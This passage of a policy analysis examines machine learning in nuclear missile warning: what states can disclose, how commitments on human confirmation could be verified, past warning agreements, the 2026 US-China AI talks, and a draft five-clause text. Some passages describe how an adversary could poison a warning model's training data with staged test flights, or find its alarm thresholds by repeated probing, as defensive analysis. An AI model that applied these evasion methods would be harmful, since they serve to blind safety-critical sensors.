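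A rival could also use borrowed testing methods to put a model into service sooner. Horowitz notes that fear of being unable to validate AI fully is a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military, and the same may be true elsewhere. However, the CNAS report warns that militaries may cut testing short if they think their rivals are about to deploy first. Evidence that the other side tests slowly and carefully would reduce that pressure. Horowitz also expects states to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident that enough of their weapons would survive an attack. If so, a rival with dependable warning may be safer, although Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet evidence to settle such questions.

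Podvig's argument still gives states good reason to choose carefully what they share. Failure reports and deception tests make officials more doubtful about their own systems. A certificate that a model has met some threshold makes them less doubtful, so states should be slower to help one another produce one.

### Which exchanges would work

Sharing vocabulary, test categories and procedures is feasible now, since it requires only writing and some meetings. The roundtable's specialists considered the science of evaluating advanced AI young and described models as very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so the texts would need regular revision. Thresholds are easy to announce, but the arithmetic makes it impossible to prove that a tool meets the stricter ones.

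Rivals could probably accept most of these exchanges because nobody would have to give up a weapon or a program. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a dialogue in which each side would share what it has learned without bargaining or making concessions. Russia is suspicious of transparency, so it would still be reluctant to discuss anything beyond vocabulary and categories. Every state would find it difficult to share its deception tests, because a list of the tricks it has tried would show rivals which ones it has not tried.

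Verification is again the weak point. The European Leadership Network (2025) sees no simple way to verify even a declaration that humans make the final decision, and a state could just as easily share a testing manual it doesn't use. Vignard argues that waiting for verification would mean waiting for years. In the meantime, joint tests would show whether a rival's specialists can use the procedures they describe, and other governments could compare failure reports with their own satellite observations, such as images of bombers preparing to take off. They could also be suspicious of a state that reported no failures, since NORAD's spokesmen expected two or three a year.

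## What can be disclosed about warning systems without weakening them

A rival can't tell from an audit result or a testing manual whether officers in the warning center work as the document describes. To prove that they do, a state would have to reveal facts about the center, some of which would help an attacker blind the sensors, fool the software or strike faster than anyone could respond. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. But an attacker can learn more from the description of a more detailed safeguard.

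José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender named this kind of problem in the title of a December 2025 Arms Control Today article, "Solving the AI-Induced Transparency Paradox in Nuclear Command and Control". Kimball cites the article as further reading on firebreaks. A state could describe a physical firebreak without describing the software on either side of it.

Machine learning makes disclosure harder. An engineer can explain a hand-written rule without handing over the program, but a rival trying to predict a learned model's behavior has reason to ask for the model itself.

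### Why monitoring stops states from agreeing

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from the puzzle that states have very rarely made arms control deals, even though both sides should want them. Two rivals that each build 100 missiles, for example, could have the same balance of power with 50 each and save money.

Under an arms limit, either state could gain by secretly building missiles while the other complied, so neither will sign unless it can see enough of the other's forces to detect cheating. But monitors who can count missiles may also learn where they are, how crews guard them and how to destroy them. A state that fears attack may therefore be safer with no deal than with monitors on its bases.

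An agreement is possible only if each side can monitor the other closely enough to expose cheating without making an attack much easier. Coe and Vaynman find that this tradeoff between transparency and security undermined arms control in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, that the problem is worst where forbidden and permitted activities share a building. Daley borrows an illustration from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that a technology's civilian uses affect how much a state must disclose before others can detect cheating. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognize, but a fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon, and an inspector who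 checks may learn a company's trade secrets.

The same satellites serve nuclear warning and missile defense. An inspector who came to a warning center to watch an officer confirm a report would also see screens that show what those satellites can and cannot detect.

For a commitment on human judgment, *a* is lower than in most arms control. If a Chinese general let software report attacks without human confirmation, an accident would be more likely but China would gain no missiles, so Washington could accept less proof than it would want for a limit on warheads. But *s* is also lower, because an attacker would want to blind the warning system first, and a state cannot close a gap in its satellite coverage as quickly as it can move its mobile missiles after inspectors leave.

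Secrecy also carries risks. Panda and McKeon (2026) point out in *Trust, but P(verify)* that governments find it harder to dismiss worst-case scenarios as the possible consequences grow. An American planner who knows nothing about how Chinese officers check an alarm may have to assume that they don't check it.

### Why states put off governing new technology

Coe and Vaynman's argument applies even to weapons that both sides understand well. States have another reason to delay governing new technology, because they want to stay flexible while they are still adopting it. Perry World House makes this point, citing Justin Key Canfil's *The Opacity Trap* (2026), which examines why states wait to govern emerging technologies.

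In a related working paper, *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil argues that restricting a technology in advance appeals only to unusually far-sighted states with reason to think their early lead will be short. A state that expects to stay ahead would see a limit as a lost advantage, and a state that has fallen behind might welcome one but has little to offer in exchange. A leading state that expects rivals to catch up, however, can use a limit to hold them where they are. Canfil tests the theory on weather weapons, deep-sea launch systems, and a new dataset of anticipatory agreements since 1850.

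On the public evidence, the United States is ahead in applying machine learning to missile warning. By Canfil's reasoning, it would accept limits only if it expected that lead to be brief. It has reason to expect this, since China can install current technology quickly. But American officials would have to believe it now, while they are still buying the software, and those who have just asked bidders for a threat-synthesis engine are unlikely to be receptive.

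Chinese officials have the opposite reason for waiting, because a promise to use machine learning only for filtering could bind them before their system is finished. A promise about what officers will see, such as each sensor's own report, would leave the officials free to choose the software.

Delay also makes a separate route for sensor reports harder to add. Engineers can add one fairly cheaply while a center is still being designed, but once the center is running, they would have to interrupt the warning system to rewire it.

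### Six things a state could disclose

A policy statement such as "an officer confirms each report of an attack before leaders receive it" gives an attacker almost no useful information, because any attacker would already assume that officers are involved. India has published more. Su and colleagues describe its political council, the only body that can authorize nuclear use, and the executive council that advises it. They also quote the commander of Russia's missile forces, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", since even the AI being introduced for routine tasks had not been fully studied. The word "currently" leaves open a later change, which is useful for a foreign reader to know. A published policy proves only that a government has made a promise, but critics can quote it if a contract or a defector later contradicts it.

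Staffing rules set how many officers are on duty, which of them must agree on an alarm, and how long they have to review it. The review time is the sensitive part. If a state announces a three-minute review, an attacker knows that no confirmed report can reach leaders until at least three minutes after the software raises an alarm. Rough American timings are already public, so the United States would lose less by disclosing its review time than Russia or China would. A state could avoid most of the harm by publishing a minimum requirement, such as that at least two officers must agree, and omitting the review time.

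Staffing rules are also harder to fake than they look, because hundreds of people work under them and some talk after they retire. Much of what outsiders know about Soviet warning and launch procedures comes from former officers such as Petrov and Danilevich. A state might keep up a false account of who checks an alarm for a few years, but doing so for 30 would be difficult, at least where former officers can speak freely.

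A system diagram showing which sensors feed which computers, and where a person has to act, would answer the questions that matter most to a partner. It would show whether sensor reports reach the officer without passing through the fusion model, and whether the warning software connects to the launch equipment. But an attacker would search it for a single relay through which everything passes. Leaving out locations and equipment names removes some of the danger.

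The United States has published part of such a diagram before, when the Senate report on the 1980 alarms described the direct lines from the sensors to the command posts. This probably did no harm, because it showed potential attackers that destroying one post would not cut the others off from the sensors. A state with spare routes can gain by disclosing them, but a state without them will keep quiet, and a rival may correctly infer from its silence that it has none.

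An attacker who knew the software's alarm thresholds for the brightness of a heat source or the number of missiles could design a dimmer rocket or fire one fewer missile. A well-meaning rival could use the thresholds to keep its tests from setting off an alarm, but it can do the same by announcing the tests.

Thresholds are also difficult to protect once a partner may run tests. A state might keep its brightness threshold secret but let foreign specialists feed signals into the real software and see only "alarm" or "no alarm". If the scale has 1,000 steps, the specialists can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each test. They will have the exact setting within ten tests, since 2^10 is 1,024. A learned model that weighs dozens of features would take many more tests, but the method is similar. This is a strong reason to hold joint tests on an invented model instead of the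 real software.

An attacker with a copy of the trained model could privately test millions of ways to disguise an attack and use only the one that works. The partner would gain little from receiving a copy, since it could not confirm that the warning center runs the same version.

Recordings in the training data would reveal which of a rival's test flights the satellites caught, how clearly, and which missile types they have never seen. The simulated attacks would show what planners expect a war to look like. Su and colleagues also warn that corrupted training data could skew a system's outputs, and a rival already supplies some of that data whenever it tests a missile. A rival that knew the next version would learn from its recent flights could sabotage it by staging a few misleading ones. But the partner would learn almost nothing from the data about whether people check the system's results.

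| Item | What an attacker gains | What a partner can conclude | Reasonable disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Almost nothing | What the government has promised | Publish it |
| Staffing rules | Minimum reaction time | Who must agree, if former officers bear it out | Publish minimum numbers, without timings |
| System diagram | Which links are worth destroying | Whether sensor reports bypass the model | Share a simplified version in confidence |
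| Thresholds | How to stay unseen or cause an alarm | How cautious the settings are | Keep secret while in service |
| Model | A private copy on which to practice deception | Little | Keep secret |
| Training data | What the sensors have seen, and how well | Little about human control | Share broad categories at most |

The conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe is therefore milder than it first appears for a commitment about human judgment, because the partner mostly needs to know about people and wiring, while the most damaging secrets are in the software. The conflict would apply fully to a commitment that limited the software itself, such as a maximum false-alarm rate.

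Even the safer items can reveal more when combined. Daley warns that analysts with AI tools can draw conclusions from data that look harmless, and that a state has to consider what a rival may infer from stored data with future tools. If a government publishes the date of each audit and has promised an extra audit whenever it retrains a model, its rivals could work out in which weeks officers are using an unfamiliar version. If it stops publishing the dates, its rivals become less sure that it is complying and ask for more intrusive verification. Daley describes this as a feedback loop and concludes that better monitoring technology can leave less room for agreement.

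### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

Inspectors have solved a version of this problem with missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, which differed because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads.

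The neutron count worked because it was a physical measurement that specialists on both sides could check. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, find nothing comparable for AI. Researchers are trying to trace how a neural network reaches its answers, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive, so a diplomat could not offer the results as proof to a suspicious government.

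Cryptography offers three partial substitutes. The simplest is a fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint, and reconstructing the file from the fingerprint is impractical. A state could publish the fingerprint of its secret confirmation procedure today and release the procedure after retiring it. Anyone could then recompute the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed the document since.

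Before fingerprinting the file, the state would have to add random characters to it. If the file contained only a threshold between 1 and 1,000, a rival could compute all 1,000 possible fingerprints in a moment and find the match. Software companies use fingerprints every day, and a defense ministry could start using them immediately. But a fingerprint proves only that a document existed on a certain date, not that officials followed it. Any officials who lied about following it would probably have retired by the time anyone could question them.

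A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without showing the data. A state might prove that the program with a certain fingerprint correctly labeled 100 agreed test tracks, without revealing the program. Daley notes that a well-designed protocol can limit what the exchange reveals, provided its assumptions hold. But the proof hides only the program, not its answers, so a partner who could choose the test tracks might still find a threshold using ten of them.

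These proofs already work in commercial products, but producing one for a large neural network takes far more computing than running the network. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that this does not show the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. The approach is still at the research stage for classified warning software.

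Attestation is meant to show which program is actually running, which fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs do not. A chip outputs the fingerprint of the program it has loaded, with a signature that is hard to forge. But both sides would have to trust the chip, and neither Russia nor the United States would install the other's chip in its warning center. Even a trustworthy chip could run the declared program in a side room while the officers used another computer.

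Daley hopes that attestation might one day help monitor the training of very large AI models, which takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power, but considers even that use unproven against a determined state. A false-track filter is much harder to monitor because it could run on an ordinary server.

All three methods also fail to verify the officer's thinking, which is the main point of a human-control commitment. A computer can record that the radar report was open on the officer's screen for three minutes before confirmation. A proof could then show that every alarm in a year's log met that standard, but not that the officer read the report or that the log was genuine.

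### What anyone can verify today

No commitment on early warning or decision support can be verified today in the arms control sense. Panda distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification. In the first, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody diverts a country's civilian nuclear material to weapons. In the second, parties to an arms control treaty check, through close inspection or from a distance, that one another's observed behavior fits the agreed limits. A promise about warning software would need the second kind, but a rival can observe almost no behavior that would show whether the promise is being kept.

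Adding inspectors would help less than one might expect. In early 1963, when Washington and Moscow were negotiating a nuclear test ban, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

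Suppose crews at a warning center skip the required confirmation on one shift in ten, and foreign observers visit at random. The chance that *n* visits catch at least one skipped confirmation is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 27% for three visits and 52% for seven. Reaching 95% would take 29 visits.

Crews would follow the rules whenever a foreign visitor was in the room, and a visit can reveal only what the hosts cannot change beforehand. The hosts can change a software setting in a second and a duty roster in an afternoon, but rerouting the cables in a command post might take weeks. If drafters want a commitment that others can check, they should therefore base as much of it as possible on wiring, for example by requiring a separate line from each sensor's processing station to the officer's screen, or a physical gap between warning software and launch equipment.

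Checking the wiring would still require an inspector inside the building, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow soon. Inspecting a separate test site, like the one NORAD built after 1979, would be less sensitive. Its cables could differ from those in the real center, but engineers want the two sites to match because tests on a different setup are of little use.

The remaining checks are what Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other without binding them. They can make a false account harder to sustain, but none would expose a state that cheats carefully.

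Exercises are probably the most useful thing to disclose. A state could invite foreign officers to a drill on invented data, hand them a list of 20 faults and let them choose which one instructors would plant. The visitors would see whether the crew found it and what the crew did next. The hosts would rehearse all 20 faults beforehand to avoid embarrassment, which would make their crews better at catching false alarms.

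Personnel exchanges would show habits that no document records, such as whether a junior officer will contradict a senior one. There is a precedent, since Russian officers sat beside Americans at a temporary warning center in Colorado around New Year 2000. The hosts would worry that visitors were studying the equipment or looking for people to recruit. Exchanges between retired officers would be a safer start, since they could compare how each side handled alarms on systems that are no longer in use.

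**Incident explanations** can be given without a visit. A state could promise to explain within two days whenever its bombers or command aircraft take off without an obvious reason. Rivals could compare the times and places it gives with what their own satellites recorded, but they could not check the cause. Even 20 explanations that matched the outside facts would be encouraging but weak evidence, because the upper bound used earlier for false alarms would still allow about one in seven to be false. Washington and Beijing may have a place to exchange such explanations. According to Lonergan, they agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for incidents involving very advanced AI, though it has no means of enforcement or verification.

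A government could start all three now, but specialists disagree on whether work on verification makes sense before rivals want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be seriously open to a deal and that there is little sign of this. Daley accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest where none exists, but Daley and Panda both want technical work to start early. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on methods for detecting nuclear tests, and negotiators later built many of its ideas into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. American and Soviet scientists also ran joint experiments at each other's test sites. Panda proposes an exchange among verification experts on AI.

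Starting early matters more if opportunities for arms control arise unexpectedly. In later research, as summarized in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman found that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. A new leader in Moscow or Beijing might be willing to talk for a year or two, and negotiators who still had to invent a way to inspect cables would probably run out of time.

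## Agreements between the United States, China and Russia

The United States and Russia have had a written agreement about missile warning since September 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or showed signs of interference, in circumstances that could lead to nuclear war. They also promised to announce planned missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. Each would maintain its own safeguards against accidental nuclear use and improve them "as it deems necessary". The accidents agreement, as diplomats call it, has no end date and did not require a US Senate vote.

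Outsiders can't easily tell how much the agreement has achieved, because governments rarely publish the messages they send under it. The agreement covers unidentified objects and interference, but it doesn't clearly cover a fault in a government's own software. In the false alarm of 1979, NORAD's screens displayed an attack that no sensor had detected, so the duty to report unidentified objects arguably did not apply. Brezhnev's private complaint to Carter suggests that Moscow was not satisfied with whatever it was told at the time.

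### What later agreements added

A second US-Soviet agreement, from May 1988, requires at least 24 hours' notice before either side launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. The two countries exchange notices in a fixed format through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The arrangement has lasted through very bad relations. In February 2023, when Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, it said it would keep sending the launch notices.

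The receiving country can compare each notice with what its own satellites detect. An officer who sees a single missile launched from the announced area on the announced day has good reason not to raise an alarm. A false notice could in theory disguise an attack, but only one that looked like a test, and tests do not involve hundreds of missiles.

In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to a more ambitious project, a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow where American and Russian officers would sit together and share launch data from both countries' satellites and radars. The two governments then argued over taxes and legal liability, and later over American missile defense. In 2009 Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised to revive the plan, but the center never opened.

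The center would have given each country a source of data that did not depend on its own software, as dual phenomenology requires. But neither country would have trusted the other's data if the other were attacking it. The center could have helped with a launch by a third country or a research rocket like the Norwegian one of 1995, but it would have helped much less with the alarm both governments feared most, a warning of an attack by the other.

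China and Russia agreed in 2009 to notify each other of launches of long-range ballistic missiles and space rockets, and extended the agreement in 2020. China will therefore accept a binding duty to give such notice, at least with a friendly neighbor. It has signed no comparable agreement with the United States, although it gave Washington advance notice when it test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

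| Agreement | What it asks for | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Notice of unidentified objects, interference with warning systems and some launches | Still exists, but does not clearly cover software faults |
| US-Soviet launch notification, 1988 | 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | Russia said it would keep it when it suspended New START |
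| US-Russian data exchange center, 2000 | Officers from both countries sharing launch data in Moscow | Never opened |
| Chinese-Russian launch notification, 2009 | Notice of long-range missile and space launches | Extended in 2020 |

The launch notices lasted because they require few resources and concern an event the receiver can see for itself. They don't limit any weapon, and a state that plans a test wants its rival to know it is only a test. The data center needed a building, a budget, legal immunities and a continuous flow of sensitive data, so a dispute could stop it at many points.

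Software is harder to fit into this pattern because a rival can observe only the consequences of an error, such as mobile missiles leaving their bases. An agreement about warning software is therefore more likely to last if it requires a country to notify its rival when an error has such consequences.

### How Washington and Beijing reached the 2024 statement

The Biden-Xi statement on human control took at least a year to reach. Before the two presidents met near San Francisco in November 2023, newspapers predicted a pledge about AI and nuclear weapons. The meeting produced only an agreement to hold government talks on AI.

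Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical specialists, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. In July 2024 China suspended its separate talks with the United States on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Those arms control talks were still suspended when the two leaders made their November statement.

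MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the United States and China negotiated only the timing and setting of their announcement, since each had already decided for its own reasons to keep humans in control. That may explain why the announcement was so short. If they are right, the same method could work for early warning only where the two countries already have similar practices. A joint statement could record that both have officers who check alarms, but it could not settle what a Chinese officer will see on a screen that engineers are still designing.

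### What the experts propose

Unofficial talks have been steadier than official ones. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI and national security. According to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from the Chinese side, the dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026 and produced three reports on terminology. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast, attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust.

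In a joint publication from the dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed ranking military uses of AI by risk. Xiao, another participant, called this a constructive starting point in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* and also wanted the two countries to recognize each other's "red lines".

The proposal closest to an upstream commitment comes from Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, in the June collection. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and thinks both sides should also consider AI's benefits there. He would break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into their deployment and decision steps, identify the risks at each, and look for limits that both countries could accept. Those steps would include early warning and attack assessment. But Sun expects nuclear transparency to remain difficult in the near term, and advises the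 two governments to deepen the principles they already share first and not to rush into military or technical cooperation.

The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (September 2026) described a more concrete set of recommendations. AI would not decide independently to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems. The two militaries would have a hotline for AI incidents, and both governments would adopt one definition of "meaningful human control", so that they could not use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. The newspaper attributes these ideas to unofficial US-Chinese dialogues in general and names only one expert, Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, so the recommendations may not be the Brookings-Tsinghua group's agreed position.

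Most of these proposals would change nothing for early warning. The first red line repeats the 2024 statement. A definition of meaningful human control would cover attack assessment only if its drafters included it. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang says researchers still need to study actual military applications before anyone can define meaningful human control in practice.

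The ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command would also matter for early warning. An officer who loses a satellite feed cannot immediately tell whether a cable has broken or a nuclear strike has begun. A program that broke into a warning network without orders could cause that confusion even if neither government wanted a crisis.

### The official dialogue of 2026

The American and Chinese governments returned to the subject after President Donald Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of setting up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", and China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that Trump and Xi had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

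It was uncertain until shortly beforehand whether the discussion would take place in September. The Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) noted a report denying that it would. The paper describes an expected American agenda of guarding against AI-directed cyberattacks and persuading AI companies to police themselves, and does not list nuclear forces as part of it.

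China's commerce ministry said the United States and China held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was apparently the September 20 meeting in New York between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, where officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, as eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported. Later that week, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi formally established the dialogue, promised another exchange by November and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

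There is no public sign that nuclear warning came up. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press account of both governments' statements, mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) attributes to Bessent the closest item on the American agenda for the next round, human authority over "consequential decisions". That phrase could cover a decision to report an attack, but it could equally refer to decisions in hospitals or banks, and China's public summary did not include it. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date for that round.

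The incident channel might still be useful for early warning if the two countries can agree on what it covers. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' texts. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese text says AI. A reader of the American version might think the channel covers only the most advanced models. That would exclude the Space Force's false-track filter, although a mistake by such a program could frighten a rival much more than most chatbot failures.

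Nobody has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents require a message, or what the other side should do when it receives one. EconoTimes cites a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria a technical fault could look like an attack.

At the same summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. This is a better channel for discussing early warning than the AI dialogue, because military personnel operate the warning centers. The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks led by economic officials, who could not commit Strategic Command or the Chinese rocket force to anything. The difficulty is partly organizational, because Beijing handles AI within its arms-control bureaucracy, according to The News International, while in Washington the National Security Council,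 the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for it.

### A technical exchange or binding safeguards

Specialists disagree about what such talks should try to achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want their exchange of testing methods to seek treaties or even shared norms. Each government would adopt good practices on their merits, whatever the other did. Under their proposal, either side could contact the other between meetings about urgent matters, and the two would consider red lines only after years of contact had built some trust.

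Others want the governments to limit themselves. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, sees no clear red line in nuclear command beyond the president's decision, but he wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two sides to define red lines for several dangers, including autonomous military escalation. The treaty that the Nobel laureates called for would go further. CNAS (2026) takes a middle position, in which the two presidents would refresh existing principles for military AI and order their militaries to hold talks on the details.

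A technical exchange has a good chance of happening. It suits rules such as officer confirmation, which protect a country whatever its rival does. MacCarthy and Schonander also include mistaken recommendations from AI systems among the risks worth discussing, though they have critical infrastructure in mind. A model that misreads a radar track is the same kind of problem.

The rule that an officer must confirm an attack could start as parallel statements by Washington and Beijing, but a duty to report false alarms needs an agreement. Washington gains little from telling Beijing about a false alarm unless Beijing knows how to interpret the message and will send one when its own system fails. Both sides have to agree on the form, deadline and recipient of these messages, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missile launch notifications in 1988.

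Skeptics of any agreement point to China's poor record on a 2015 deal to limit cyber-theft, and CNAS accepts that record as a reason for vigilance. But cheating on that deal could yield stolen secrets, whereas secretly skipping checks on missile warnings would mainly endanger the cheater, which makes a promise to keep those checks safer to make.

### China's new posture and its old suspicions

China used to plan to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate, and it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. A false alarm might have caused panic but was very unlikely to cause a launch. If China now intends to launch on warning, an error in its software directly endangers the United States, and American officials have a much stronger reason to ask how Chinese officers check an alarm.

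China also has a new interest in advance notice of missile tests. The United States regularly test-fires land-based missiles from California toward the Marshall Islands, and China will have to recognize these launches as tests when its early-warning satellites detect them. Advance notice becomes a safety measure, rather than a courtesy, once China no longer waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

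Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build its missile-warning system. If that help extended to software and procedures, China may have adopted the Russian practice of automatically passing threat levels up the chain of command. American silo-based missiles fired at China would also cross Russian territory, so Russian officers would have to decide within minutes whether Russia was the target. No agreement between any two of the three countries deals with this situation.

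China is suspicious of American risk-reduction offers for several reasons. It has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it depends more on secrecy about where they are and how they would be launched. In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian argues that AI-assisted surveillance and strike systems could tempt the stronger side to try to destroy the other's nuclear forces, while the weaker side might feel it had to use its weapons before losing them. A Chinese planner who thinks this way would see American questions about China's warning procedures as an attempt to gather intelligence.

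Chinese officials also dislike arrangements that make American military activity near China safer for the Americans, and some have compared them to giving seat belts to a speeding driver. Beijing's decision to suspend arms-control talks in 2024 shows that it is prepared to use such contacts as leverage in disputes over Taiwan.

Recent disputes over cyberspace and satellites have made matters worse. In a policy brief, Jiang (2026) cites China's complaint to the UN that SpaceX satellites twice came too close to its space station, and its accusation that the United States broke into its national time center. Satellites and communication networks depend on precise time signals, so a break-in there would worry a military that is building a warning system. According to another CISS account, distrust has spread to AI, and each government treats the other's products as possible security threats.

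Before the September talks, a post from China's state broadcaster set two conditions for discussing AI. Washington should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and it should first prove that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks American law already meets much of the second condition. In talks on nuclear systems, Beijing could ask whether a rule requiring confirmation by officers would bind the software for Golden Dome as firmly as China's new warning center. Washington would want missile defense exempt, so an American negotiator would need a good answer.

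A better-worded offer would not remove these suspicions, some of which reflect real American advantages. They suggest that the United States should first ask for commitments that reveal nothing about where China's weapons are, and take on the same commitments on the same day.

### Washington and Moscow after New START

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on February 5, 2026. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020 and never resumed. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump declined to extend the treaty and called for a new, more modern one. On the day New START expired, the two countries agreed to restore high-level contacts between their militaries.

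Prospects for a replacement look poor. Russia wants future limits to include Britain and France and objects to Golden Dome, while the United States wants the limits to include China. Russia is more doubtful about new risk-reduction measures than about its existing notifications and hotlines. However, according to a November 2026 headline in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, China's foreign ministry is in contact with Russia and the United States about a possible three-way summit.

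A new treaty on warning software is therefore unlikely, but the United States and Russia may not need one. The 1971 agreement provides for consultations on how to carry it out and on possible amendments. The two countries could use these to agree that the duty to report unexplained events in warning systems also covers false alarms caused by a state's own software. Both would be clarifying a promise that has been in force for more than 50 years, which Russian officials could defend at home more easily than a new concession to the United States.

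### A minimal text, and what each side would strike

A two-party text could build on these precedents:

> (1) Each side shall announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours in advance, giving the date, the launch area and the impact area. (2) Before telling its leaders that a missile attack is under way, each side shall have an officer compare the warning with at least one sensor's own report. (3) If a sensor or software error leads one side to raise the alert level of its nuclear forces, that side shall tell the other as soon as it recognizes the error. (4) Neither side shall let software enter or attack the other's missile-warning network without a human order. (5) Officers from both sides shall meet once a year to agree on what the terms in this text mean.

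The text never mentions AI, so nobody has to decide whether a filter counts as "super intelligence". It also provides the criterion that LaRoche finds missing, because a change in alert level is a clear event that a rival can sometimes see.

Notice of missile launches should remain in every version of an agreement, since the United States and Russia already notify each other, as do China and Russia. China might add a pledge that neither side will use nuclear weapons first, since Qi wants a mutual promise to stabilize the relationship. The United States would remove that pledge because it has never adopted a no-first-use policy.

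The United States, Russia and China would each have a different problem with the confirmation rule. The Pentagon would mainly ask for the missile-defense exemption, and Russia would resist changing its automated procedures. China could accept the principle, since Sun's approach allows AI in the process while seeking limits at each step. But Sun's caution about technical cooperation suggests that Beijing would remove the reference to a sensor's own report and keep a general sentence about human control.

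The duty to report false alarms is the one Beijing is most likely to reject. By reporting one, China would admit that its new warning system had failed and reveal that its nuclear forces had moved, and Sun expects this kind of openness to be difficult. The United States published much the same information about its 1980 alarms, so it would find the duty embarrassing but familiar. Russia already has a related duty under the 1971 agreement.

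The United States and China would disagree over the wording of the clause on warning networks. Jiang's proposal covers only autonomous attacks, and both governments could probably accept that. Washington would want to delete "enter", because US Cyber Command has a policy, "defend forward", of working inside foreign networks to disrupt threats before they reach American ones. Beijing would prefer to delete "without a human order", which would turn the clause into a ban on all such intrusions, and Washington would refuse.

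An annual meeting on terminology seems harmless, and MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome it. China might hand the work to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which already has experience defining terms. Russia might agree to a glossary but refuse to discuss what the terms describe.

| Clause | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch notice | Keep | Keep, and ask for no first use | Keep; already does it |
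| Officer's confirmation | Keep, with missile defense exempt | Reduce to a general principle | Strike or soften |
| Report of a false alarm | Keep reluctantly | Strike | Keep, as a reading of the 1971 agreement |
| No autonomous attack on warning networks | Strike "enter" | Widen to all attacks | Probably keep |
| Annual meeting on terms | Keep | Pass to unofficial experts | Limit to a glossary |

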